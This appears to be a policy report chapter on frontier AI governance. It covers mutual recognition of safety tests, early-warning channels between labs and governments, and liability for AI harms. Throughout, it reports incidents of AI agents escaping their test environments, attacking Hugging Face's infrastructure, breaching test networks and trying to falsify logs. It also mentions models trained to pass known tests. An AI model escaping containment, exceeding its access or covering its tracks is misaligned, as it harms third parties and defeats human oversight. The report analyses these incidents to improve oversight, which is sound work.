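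The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* supports recognising the shallower tests and not the deeper ones because recognition should rest on a level that members can achieve in common, with comparable and reproducible results. A deeper examination depends more on the examiners' skill, so one country has less reason to assume that another's laboratory would reach the same verdict.

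A similar limit could work for AI. Authorities could accept each other's scores on automated tests with fixed questions and published settings, after checking that different institutes get the same scores. They could treat the findings of experts who spend weeks attacking a model as useful information, without having to accept them. Recognition would therefore save the least money on expert testing, which is the most expensive kind and probably matters most for the gravest dangers.

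A country can also join the arrangement without issuing certificates, as Cyprus did in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. This would suit country C in the bank example, which has no institute of its own. C would depend entirely on other members to ensure that testing is honest, but it would have some protection because members that issue certificates must let experts from other countries review how they work.

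### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, the manufacturer's home authority certifies a new aircraft, and other authorities decide how much of the work to repeat. *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, finds that American and European certification are largely similar. It attributes this to a 2008 agreement, which took effect in 2011 and lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) streamline their checks of each other's approvals. AIN (2021) reported that Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, said the agreement had led to less and less European involvement in projects the FAA had approved.

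Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a software function called MCAS pushed the nose down. The FAA then asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA had delegated a high share of the approvals to a unit of Boeing's own employees, some of whom reportedly worked under undue pressure. Boeing had designed the flight control function MCAS for high-speed turns and then adapted it for low speeds, which made it much more aggressive. But some of the certification documents did not reflect the change, and the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA board that assesses pilot training was not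 fully aware of MCAS either, because the draft pilots' manual no longer described it.

A European passenger therefore relied on EASA, which relied partly on the FAA, which relied on Boeing. EASA had also carried out its own validation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that most aviation authorities delegate, and that even extensive delegation is compatible with safety if the authority supervises it properly. Ky thought Europe's system was better structured, but he admitted that it was "simply impossible" for an agency with 800 staff to examine every manufacturer's software analysis (AIN, 2019). The weakness was that an FAA certificate did not show how much of the underlying work the FAA had done itself.

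EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. Before letting the aircraft fly again, it insisted on certifying Boeing's design changes itself and asked for a broader review of the safety-critical systems. In January 2021 Ky announced that EASA would also take a more independent role on other American aircraft. According to AIN's *Dickson* (2021), the FAA's administrator told members of Congress that his agency was working with EASA to keep such reviews consistent with the agreement.

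The FAA and EASA kept mutual recognition. More recently, Shepardson reported for Reuters that officials on both sides described much better relations and that the agencies were working on an agreement to share certification data. EASA could increase its own checks within the existing arrangement because it had kept the necessary staff and legal power. An authority that had closed its testing department to save money would have had to accept the FAA's findings or ban the aircraft.

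### BCCI and the missing home authority

No authority effectively supervised the whole of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), whereas it was clear which authority was supposed to check the 737 MAX. BCCI operated in about 70 countries, and its managers ran much of the business from London. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, and its two main banks were registered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. Luxembourg's regulator was formally the home authority, although most of the business was elsewhere. Until 1987, different firms audited the two main banks, so neither auditor had a full view of the group.

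Authorities in several countries closed BCCI in July 1991, after its auditors told the Bank of England about fraud on a huge scale. The following year the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, issued four minimum standards for international banks:

- A capable home authority supervises the whole group on a consolidated basis, which means that it examines the combined business and not just each company in it.
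- Both the home and the host authority give their consent before the bank opens an office abroad.
- The home authority has the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices.
- A host authority that finds any of these standards unmet can restrict the bank's local business or refuse to admit it.

Under these standards, the host authority must find out whether a capable authority examines the entire bank, but it does not have to do the examination itself. Applied to AI, the first standard would require a home authority to oversee all of a developer's models, including those the developer uses only internally. American developers probably have no such authority, since federal testing of their models is voluntary and its detailed rules are secret. A bank regulator would have good grounds to refuse entry to a foreign bank under similar supervision.

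The comparison has limits, because a bank normally needs a licence before it opens a branch. A developer can serve customers over the internet without an office in their country, so it may never need the host authority's consent. The closest equivalent to a licence is the EU's rule that foreign developers must first appoint a representative.

### Conditions for relying on a test of a frontier model

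These cases suggest five conditions for safely relying on another authority's tests. The other authority should have shown that it is competent, tested the same version, and used comparable methods. It should report any changes, and the relying authority should keep the right to retest. All five conditions are harder to meet for a frontier model than for a firewall or an aircraft.

A Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version and configuration of a product. For an AI model, the version would have to include the weights, the standing instructions, the filters and the tools. A test with the filters off does not show whether the released product would refuse a dangerous request. Developers can identify the weights with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. If the tested and released weights have the same hash, they are the same weights.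 But an authority that receives only the hash has to trust the developer to give customers the matching file.

The certificate should also list the languages and software covered by the test. Ten languages and three kinds of software make 30 combinations, and an English test with one kind of software covers one of them. An authority in Kenya could accept the English results and add its own tests in Swahili, which would be much cheaper than starting again. The home authority also has reason to want the Kenyan results, because an attacker in London can exploit weak safeguards in Swahili by using a translation program.

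Authorities have to compromise on how similar to make their methods, because two that test in exactly the same way will also make the same mistakes. They could agree on a core set of tests, the grading criteria and the form of their records, while each keeps some questions and techniques to itself. The shared tests would show whether the authorities get the same results under the same conditions. The private ones would make their errors less correlated, and developers would find it harder to train a model to pass them.

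A competent tester must be able to do more than run the software. After the 737 MAX, a relying authority should ask which parts of a test the other authority did itself, which it left to the developer or a private firm, and who supervised that firm. It could also give the tester models with planted faults. If the tester missed 4 of 20, the estimated miss rate would be 20 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from about 6 to 44 per cent. A useful estimate would need a few hundred planted faults, and even then the planted faults might be easier to find than natural ones.

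Notice of changes is perhaps the hardest condition to meet, because developers can update a model every few weeks. In aviation, when a manufacturer changes an approved design, the parts that the change does not affect need no new assessment. This rule applied to the 737 MAX, which descended from an aircraft first certified in 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how systems interact.

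A rule for AI models could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer must report any update that raises a model's score on a hacking test by more than 5 per cent. Twelve monthly updates of 2 per cent each would raise the score by 27 per cent in a year, and the developer would not have to report any of them. The rule would work better if developers measured each update against the last version an authority had tested. The third update would then score 6.1 per cent above that version, so the developer would have to report it.

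Frequent updates are also a reason to certify a developer's practices as well as its models. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) recommend that certificates emphasise lasting governance criteria, such as ethics training for developers, and that technical criteria be adjusted as the technology changes. A check on whether a developer tests every update before release would remain useful longer than a test score for one version of the model. But Cihon and colleagues also warn of a common failure in which an organisation displays a certificate without putting its substance into practice, so certifying a developer's procedures cannot replace testing the model.

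The right to retest a model is of little use without access to it, which AISI, unlike the EU, has no legal power to demand. An authority also has to use the right sometimes, or its staff will forget how to test. If it retested a random fifth of models with an independent test, the share of dangerous models that passed would fall only from 20 to 16.8 per cent. The larger benefit would be that the first tester would know another authority might check its work, and the second would learn how often their results disagreed.

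### Certifying countries instead of companies

Checking all five conditions for every model would cancel much of the saving from relying on another authority's tests. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify countries instead. This International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country had adopted them in law and could enforce them. National regulators would still deal with the companies. The standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for firms that train large models and for data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips.

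Much of the design comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines, but leaves it to individual countries to close their airspace. The FAA, for example, can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country does not meet the international standards. In the AI version, certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

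Trade bans usually have a free-rider problem, because each country would like the others to bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that impose the ban. A country that kept importing from uncertified countries would then lose its own certificate and therefore its access to the other members' markets. They cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

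Certification of this kind avoids some of the trouble with model updates, because regulators change more slowly than models. It could also help small countries, because the organisation would monitor companies for governments that asked. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) places this monitoring midway between letting countries report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement, and sending inspectors into large data centres.

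Trager and colleagues acknowledge serious difficulties with their proposal. The great powers share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests diverge on AI, and some may use the organisation to learn about a rival's companies. Its staff would need technical knowledge to write good standards, and that knowledge could leak. If a country with a large market left, others might follow until the trade rules collapsed. The proposal would be particularly weak without the United States, and Trump's dismissal of worldwide AI regulation makes US participation unlikely for now.

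Concern about leaks is also why the plan leaves inspection of leading companies to their home governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) envisages a more intrusive agency, whose auditors might eventually run tests inside countries' data centres. The auditors would rely less on what the home authority reports, but would see more of what companies want to keep secret. The paper therefore calls for pilot projects to find ways to inspect without spreading that information.

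The import ban would be hard to enforce. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, and a customs officer would also need to know which models a product uses. A vendor in a certified country could build its product on a model from an uncertified country without its customers finding out.

Even a country that deserves its certificate can approve an unsafe product. Before the 737 MAX crashes, any such scheme would have certified the United States, which had had only one airline passenger death in more than ten years, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, but the certificate would have included nothing about MCAS. A host authority could use a country's certificate to decide how much to test, but it would still need to examine some models itself, starting with those for which the home authority had left most of the work to the developer.

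## How can labs and governments warn each other in time?

An authority that relies on another country's tests also needs to know when somebody finds a fault the tests missed. Other developers need to know too, because their models may have the same fault. The reporting laws in California, New York and the EU mostly cover reports to a regulator about incidents that have already happened, whereas a warning is meant to reach people who can still prevent or limit the harm.

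The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities. Information sharing is continuous, usually voluntary and runs in several directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is the urgent work to contain damage. A warning to another company or country has to be as fast as incident response, but most existing channels are designed for sharing or reporting.

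### What a warning system has to settle

A warning system has to act before harm is confirmed if it is to protect the first victim, but it will swamp its users if it passes on every oddity. Suppose a developer finds a fault that a competitor may share. Checking for it would cost the competitor €5,000 in staff time, and early notice would save it €500,000 if it has the fault. The warning is worth sending if the chance that the competitor has the fault is above 5,000 ÷ 500,000, or 1 per cent. When Anthropic learned in July that its outside tester's practice networks were open to the internet, the chance that the tester's other clients had the same problem was surely higher than that. But with a threshold this low, as many as 99 warnings in 100 could be false alarms, and people stop reading warnings that are usually false. Senders could reduce the problem by stating how urgent each warning is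 and how sure they are.

The first message can be short, but it should give the time and nature of the event, the systems that may be exposed, what the recipient can do at once and whom to call. The cause can follow later. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies that would have to meet reporting deadlines, objects to deadlines that assume a company has already finished its analysis, because they lead to unreliable reports. That is a good reason not to demand an explanation within a day, but it doesn't justify delaying a two-line alert.

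If every country keeps a direct line to every other, ten countries need 45 lines and 50 countries need 1,225. With a central office, 50 countries need only 50 lines, but one leak or political quarrel there affects everybody. Under either arrangement, participants need named contacts who answer at night, or a warning may sit unread, as OpenAI's message to Services Australia did for almost 36 hours.

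How quickly a warning must arrive depends on how quickly the harm spreads. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about three days. A warning sent within 24 hours might have helped during the attack, but a report that met California's 15-day limit could have arrived long after it ended.

The sender of a warning may also want legal protection. In American aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for inadvertent mistakes reported within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could stop courts from using a warning as proof of fault, which would give developers less reason to delay one. Victims could still use the developer's logs as evidence.

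### Why companies and governments hold back

A useful warning can give away a trade secret. To explain that a new model can get around a common safeguard, a developer may have to reveal that the model exists and roughly how good it is. Restricting how recipients use the information helps, but a competitor's engineers will still know what they have read.

Competition law is a smaller obstacle than some companies suggest. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reviews what American officials said about it in September 2026. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption for AI companies "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way to keep out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited labs to bring him specific concerns. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the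 two agencies said companies could generally share technical details of cyber threats without breaking the law.

A message such as "this prompt defeats our filter, so check yours" closely resembles those exchanges. Adding "we are delaying our next model, and you should too" is riskier. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors about this harder case, in which competitors agree to slow the release of new capabilities. Users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over their public support for pacing AI development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. New guidance would not prevent such lawsuits, because it governs only what the agencies choose to prosecute, though a court might find it persuasive. A cautious lawyer would therefore remove any mention of release dates from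 a warning, even though a competitor's decision to delay a model is good evidence that the fault is serious.

Other lawsuits are a greater worry, because a warning is a written admission that something went wrong. In guidance issued on 3 December, the Justice Department said that it would prosecute AI misconduct and that companies should detect and fix problems quickly (Smalley, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, 2026). A company could take this as a reason to warn others at once or to say nothing until its lawyers have finished. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of a cyber threat in the prescribed way, but in mid-November EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) described it as close to expiry. Even if Congress renews the Act, it may not protect a warning that a model can help design a pathogen, because it was written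 for hacking.

Governments have a similar problem with classified information, such as the findings of CAISI's classified tests. Intelligence agencies often split a report in two, with the source and method above a line and a less secret version below it. The lower part could tell a hospital which software to update without revealing how anyone knew.

The last obstacle is that a precise warning may reveal how to carry out the attack. If a developer sends a working jailbreak to six companies, it can leak from six more places. The developer could send only a hash of the prompt, but a hash matches only exact copies, so an attacker could escape detection by changing one word. A general description is safer to send, but recipients cannot use it to test their own models. The usual compromise in computer security is to give the full method only to those who can fix the flaw, and to publish it after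 they have fixed it. This works less well for open models, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, runs the main channel between labs. Its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. In June 2026, when its executive director testified to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026), the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

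The agreement covers information about flaws in frontier models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data, and threats to the models, such as attempts to steal or manipulate them. It also covers capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including helping with biological weapons, hacking and acting autonomously. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing tests or preparing for incidents. These limits address the fears about trade secrets and competition law fairly well.

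It is hard to judge how well the agreement works. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, reports that members have exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and have used it to make their models safer. It gives no dates, numbers or examples of a harm that a member avoided. The need for secrecy explains some of these omissions, but the Forum could publish how many warnings it passed on and how long they took without revealing their contents.

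The best-known use of the channel in 2026 was partly commercial. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who trained models on the outputs of American ones. This copying can be a safety problem if the copy lacks the original's safeguards. But it also costs the American companies money, so their cooperation does not show that a company would share a warning that embarrassed it.

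The breaches during Irregular's tests were a case of that sort, and all four developers involved were members of the Forum. According to the companies' accounts, Anthropic told Irregular, and Irregular told the others. None of them has said that a warning went through the Forum. The agreement may not have covered the fault, which lay in a supplier's network and was neither a flaw in a model nor an attack on one. A member could have argued that the breaches revealed a dangerous degree of autonomy, but it had no duty to do so. Adding faults in test environments and at shared suppliers to the agreement would make clear that it covers them.

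The agreement's other limit is its membership, which did not include Irregular, xAI or any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, and to build channels to governments. Including testing firms would be at least as useful, because a testing firm may be the only party that sees the same fault at several laboratories.

### Washington's sharing centre and clearinghouse

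In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banking, electricity and other industries already have such centres, where members share information about threats. The AI centre does not seem to have opened.

The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would be an obvious host. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centres. But CISA was missing from the White House's new AI task force, and experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

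The cybersecurity clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, has made more progress. Trump's June executive order required it, and *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that it launched in July as a joint project of the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon. Its software followed in August. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the software collects reports of flaws found by AI, checks them, removes duplicates and passes valid ones to CISA's existing disclosure platform. If five companies' models find the same flaw in a free program, its volunteer maintainers should receive a single report that has already been checked.

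The White House has not named the participants. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* says they include developers of open-source AI models, while an official quoted by Gold spoke of open-source software partners, which could be different organisations. Participation is voluntary, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says companies still need to consider liability and confidentiality before they join.

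Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds in software and has no obvious place for a warning about the AI itself. In the Hugging Face case, it could have processed the flaws in JFrog's server software, but it was not designed to tell other developers that agents were escaping from their tests.

### Between allies and between rivals

The Five Eyes alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States has shared intelligence for decades, and Britain and Canada agreed in October to use it for AI security. It already has secure lines and staff with clearances, which largely solves the problem of sharing classified information. But the alliance can pass on only what one of its governments knows. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's email rather than through the alliance.

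The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has worked on the separate problem of standardising incident reports. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as the harm, the people affected and the system involved. If Japan and France both used them, officials could compare their reports and notice when two incidents had the same cause. However, the framework does not provide staff to receive reports around the clock.

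The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents after their presidents met in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ slightly. Washington promised the next exchange on AI risks "by November", while Beijing promised it "in November". Only Washington called the subject super intelligence. Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline or lists what a message must contain.

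VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* collected experts' views on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger its use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. This is the more pressing problem, since the US has no general federal law requiring such reports. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese portal in June, a hotline to Beijing would not have helped, because OpenAI took weeks to find out what its agent had done.

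It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech reported on 11 November that the US had begun the work by establishing the dialogue and that the two countries were setting up the channel. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development. Neither government seems to have confirmed a meeting since then.

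### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies from several continents signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) after a remote meeting led by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The declaration contains three commitments.

Under the first, policymakers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse and loss of control. They will build on existing work, such as the work of the international network of AI safety institutes. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing methods and results.

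The second commitment is that everyone in the AI ecosystem should be responsible according to their role. The signatories promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent outside evaluation. Policymakers recognise that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support independent evaluation where appropriate, and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. They also acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards and the need for internal governance that protects their researchers who raise concerns.

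The third commitment concerns information sharing, reporting and early warning. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control and earlier signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other. Policymakers also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. But on a joint system, the signatories recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

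That wording leaves open whether there will be a mechanism at all. The declaration is not a treaty and specifies no office, deadline or threshold. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties either, and that Japan's prime minister said states might take different approaches to monitoring models. The text probably had to be vague to get so many signatures in one day. But it commits companies and governments to the same list of problems, which makes it easier to ask them next year what they have done.

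| | Signed, according to the Dutch government | Did not sign, according to the same list |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone | Among others, the United States, China, Australia, India, Germany, South Korea and the EU as a body |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Among others, Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers |

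Canada's list, as relayed in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), left out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but added LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri and the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration is open to new signatories, so the lists may have been compiled at different times.

The absence of the US and Chinese governments matters most, because most leading developers are in their jurisdictions. Half of the Frontier Model Forum's members are also missing. But OpenAI and Hugging Face, the developer and the victim in the year's best-known breach, both signed the declaration.

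### The nuclear notification treaty of 1986

Governments have agreed before on a duty to warn each other about accidents with a dangerous technology. The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had noticed radioactive dust. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it took effect in October.

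The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to give notice if an accident on its territory or under its control releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's safety. The duty applies even before harm is proven. The state must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the states that may be affected, which it can reach directly or through the IAEA. The treaty sets no deadline in hours and no penalty. It does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although they may do so voluntarily. Any AI treaty between military powers would probably contain a similar exception.

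Governments have a mixed record of warning each other about nuclear accidents. During the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan was in contact with the IAEA from the first day, but South Korea complained the next month that it had received no warning before the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a cause, and none reported one. France's nuclear safety institute calculated that the release had probably come from between the Volga and the Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so a government could also have argued that the treaty did not require notice.

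### When nobody knows whose model it was

The treaty places its duty on the state where the accident happens, which normally knows about it first. With AI, the victim may see the damage weeks before the developer does, and may be unable to tell where it came from. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*, Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of its attacker's actions without learning which model was behind them, and could not rule out an open model on somebody's private computers. When its staff tried to analyse the records with commercial models, the models' filters wrongly flagged them as attackers and blocked their requests, so they used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, instead.

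Several features of the treaty would still work in such a case, while others would have to change.

| Feature | Nuclear treaty | AI incident of unknown origin |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may affect another state | Could stay much the same: behaviour that may affect systems elsewhere |
| Sender | The state responsible for the facility | Whoever detects the incident, including the victim |
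| Content | Time, place, type of accident, known or assumed cause, size of the release, weather, protective measures | Time, affected systems, flaws used, server and account names, protective measures, with the cause left open |
| Recipients | Affected states and the IAEA | Possible victims, and all developers that could search their own logs |
| Contacts | Each state names a contact point that is always available | The same, for companies as well as states |
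| Follow-up | The state adds information and answers questions | The same, plus a duty on developers to answer "is this yours?" |

Changing who receives warnings could have saved time in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the same attack separately until they compared evidence. If Hugging Face knew the name of the agents' outside account when it published its notice, a central office could have sent that name to every large developer, and OpenAI could have searched for it three days before its own alert.

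Matching traces will not always show whose model was responsible. The agents in that attack tried to falsify logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, so investigators need records from both ends. A developer can search only its own servers, so it cannot find traces of an open model that somebody runs privately. A government or company can also lie about what it finds, and investigators have no independent check like the wind calculations that pointed to the Urals in 2017. A warning that lists the flaws the attacker used still lets other organisations repair them, so the sender should not wait to find out whose model it was.

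## Can shared liability make each party check the others?

If investigators find out whose model caused the damage, liability rules determine who has to pay for it. These rules also give companies that expect to pay for accidents a reason to spend money on preventing them. The companies have to work out which checks are worth making, so a regulator doesn't need to know.

### Who pays, and how much

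*Panel* (Keith, 2026), an account of a congressional event, lists the four things a negligence claim generally requires: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Strict liability removes the second requirement, so a company can owe compensation no matter how careful it was. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrongdoing, as an employer is for an employee's.

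When more than one defendant is liable, each pays only its own share under several liability, but the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them under joint and several liability. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, imagine an injury worth $100,000 for which the victim is 1 per cent at fault, a rich defendant 1 per cent and a poorer one 98 per cent. The victim's share comes off first, which leaves $99,000. The rich defendant would owe $1,000 under several liability, but might have to pay all $99,000 under joint and several liability. It could then claim $98,000 from the other defendant, which lawyers call contribution, but it would recover only as much as that defendant could pay. Some American states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to defendants with about half the fault or more.

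### When does a check pay for itself?

Suppose a developer can run a check that costs $0.4m and cuts the chance of a $100m loss from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected loss falls from $2m to $1m, so the check is worth running. But the developer will compare the cost with its own saving, which depends on how much of the loss it would bear.

| Developer bears | Its expected saving | Does it make the check? |
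|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | $1m | Yes |
| Half the loss | $0.5m | Yes |
| A third of the loss | $0.33m | No |
| $10m, because a contract caps its share | $0.1m | No |

The check pays for itself only if the developer bears more than 40 per cent of the loss. Sharing liability can therefore discourage checking. If a developer, a modifier and a deployer each bore a third, none would pay for the check alone, although together they would save $1m. They could each pay about $0.13m towards it, but they would first have to know that the check was worth making and agree on who should do it.

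Contracts can shift losses away from the party best placed to prevent them. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the updated commercial terms of one large AI provider, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms bind only the companies that accept them. A $10m liability cap, for example, limits what the deployer can recover from the developer, but an outsider harmed by the model can still sue the developer for more. The developer can protect itself from such suits by making the deployer promise to reimburse it, which works as long as the deployer can pay.

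The choice between the two sharing rules matters a great deal if the deployer is insolvent. In the next table, a court has found the developer 30 per cent at fault and the deployer 70 per cent. The deployer has only $5m, while the developer can pay whatever it owes.

| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $30m | $95m |
| Deployer pays | $5m | $5m |
| Victims' uncompensated loss | $65m | None |
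| Developer's expected saving from the check | $0.3m | $0.95m |

The developer skips the check under several liability but makes it under joint and several liability, which also gives it a reason to look into its customer, the deployer. It might ask for proof of insurance, inspect how the deployer uses the model or refuse to sell to it. This is the clearest way liability can make one company check another.

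However, the incentive works mainly on the party with money. The deployer can lose at most $5m under either rule, so an equally effective check of its own would save it only $0.05m. A developer with thousands of small customers may also find it cheaper to drop some of them than to vet them all.

### Dividing the blame

The example assumes a 30:70 split, which would be much harder to prove. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which one company supplies data, a second trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. It argues that under joint and several liability, it is hard to prove how much each company contributed. But this problem is worse for victims under several liability, because their compensation depends on the split. Under the joint rule, the defendants, who have the logs, can argue about the split among themselves after the victim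 has been paid.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how people divide blame by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, which included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. In the first round, 36 per cent of them assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot be at fault in law, and asked them to divide the fault again between the victim, the deployer and the user. Jurors moved some of the AI's blame to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

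Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would help when the blame shifts to a user with no money, but not when it shifts to the victim, whose share is deducted from the damages before anyone pays. The participants also decided alone and online, whereas real jurors discuss a case and may correct one another.

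The experiment had no separate developer, on the reasoning that developers and deployers can divide liability by contract. That is reasonable if the only question is how to compensate the victim. But a contract that satisfies both companies can leave the developer with too little reason to make a worthwhile check, as the $10m cap showed.

### Strict liability or negligence?

In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been vicariously liable. But the law does not treat an AI system as a person who can commit a wrong, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent. Weil thinks this would be difficult, even though OpenAI had identified itself and could afford to pay, because nobody has established what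 counts as reasonable care in testing a frontier model and the developer holds most of the evidence.

Weil's solution is strict liability, which already applies to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. These activities remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and he puts frontier AI in the same category. OpenAI had trained its models not to behave this way and had tried to isolate the test, but the agents still got out. But Weil wrote in July, before it emerged that OpenAI had missed warnings in May and June. The missed warnings would make negligence easier to prove than he expected, and they make the breach a weaker example of a risk that persists despite reasonable care.

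Other lawyers think negligence may be enough. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah says the question under negligence is whether the company was careless or nobody could have foreseen the accident. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington expects the lack of precedent to help the first defendant but not later ones. He said proving that someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

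Negligence can even provide a stronger incentive than strict liability. If a court were certain to hold the developer liable for skipping the $0.4m check and to excuse it for making the check, making it would save the developer the full $2m of expected liability. Under strict liability it would save only $1m, because the developer would still pay for accidents the check doesn't prevent. But if victims could prove the omission in only one case in ten, the saving under negligence would fall to $0.2m and the developer would skip the check. It would break even if victims could prove the omission in one case in five. Negligence may therefore work well for simple precautions, such as confirming that a practice network is closed, and badly for training decisions that outsiders can hardly reconstruct.

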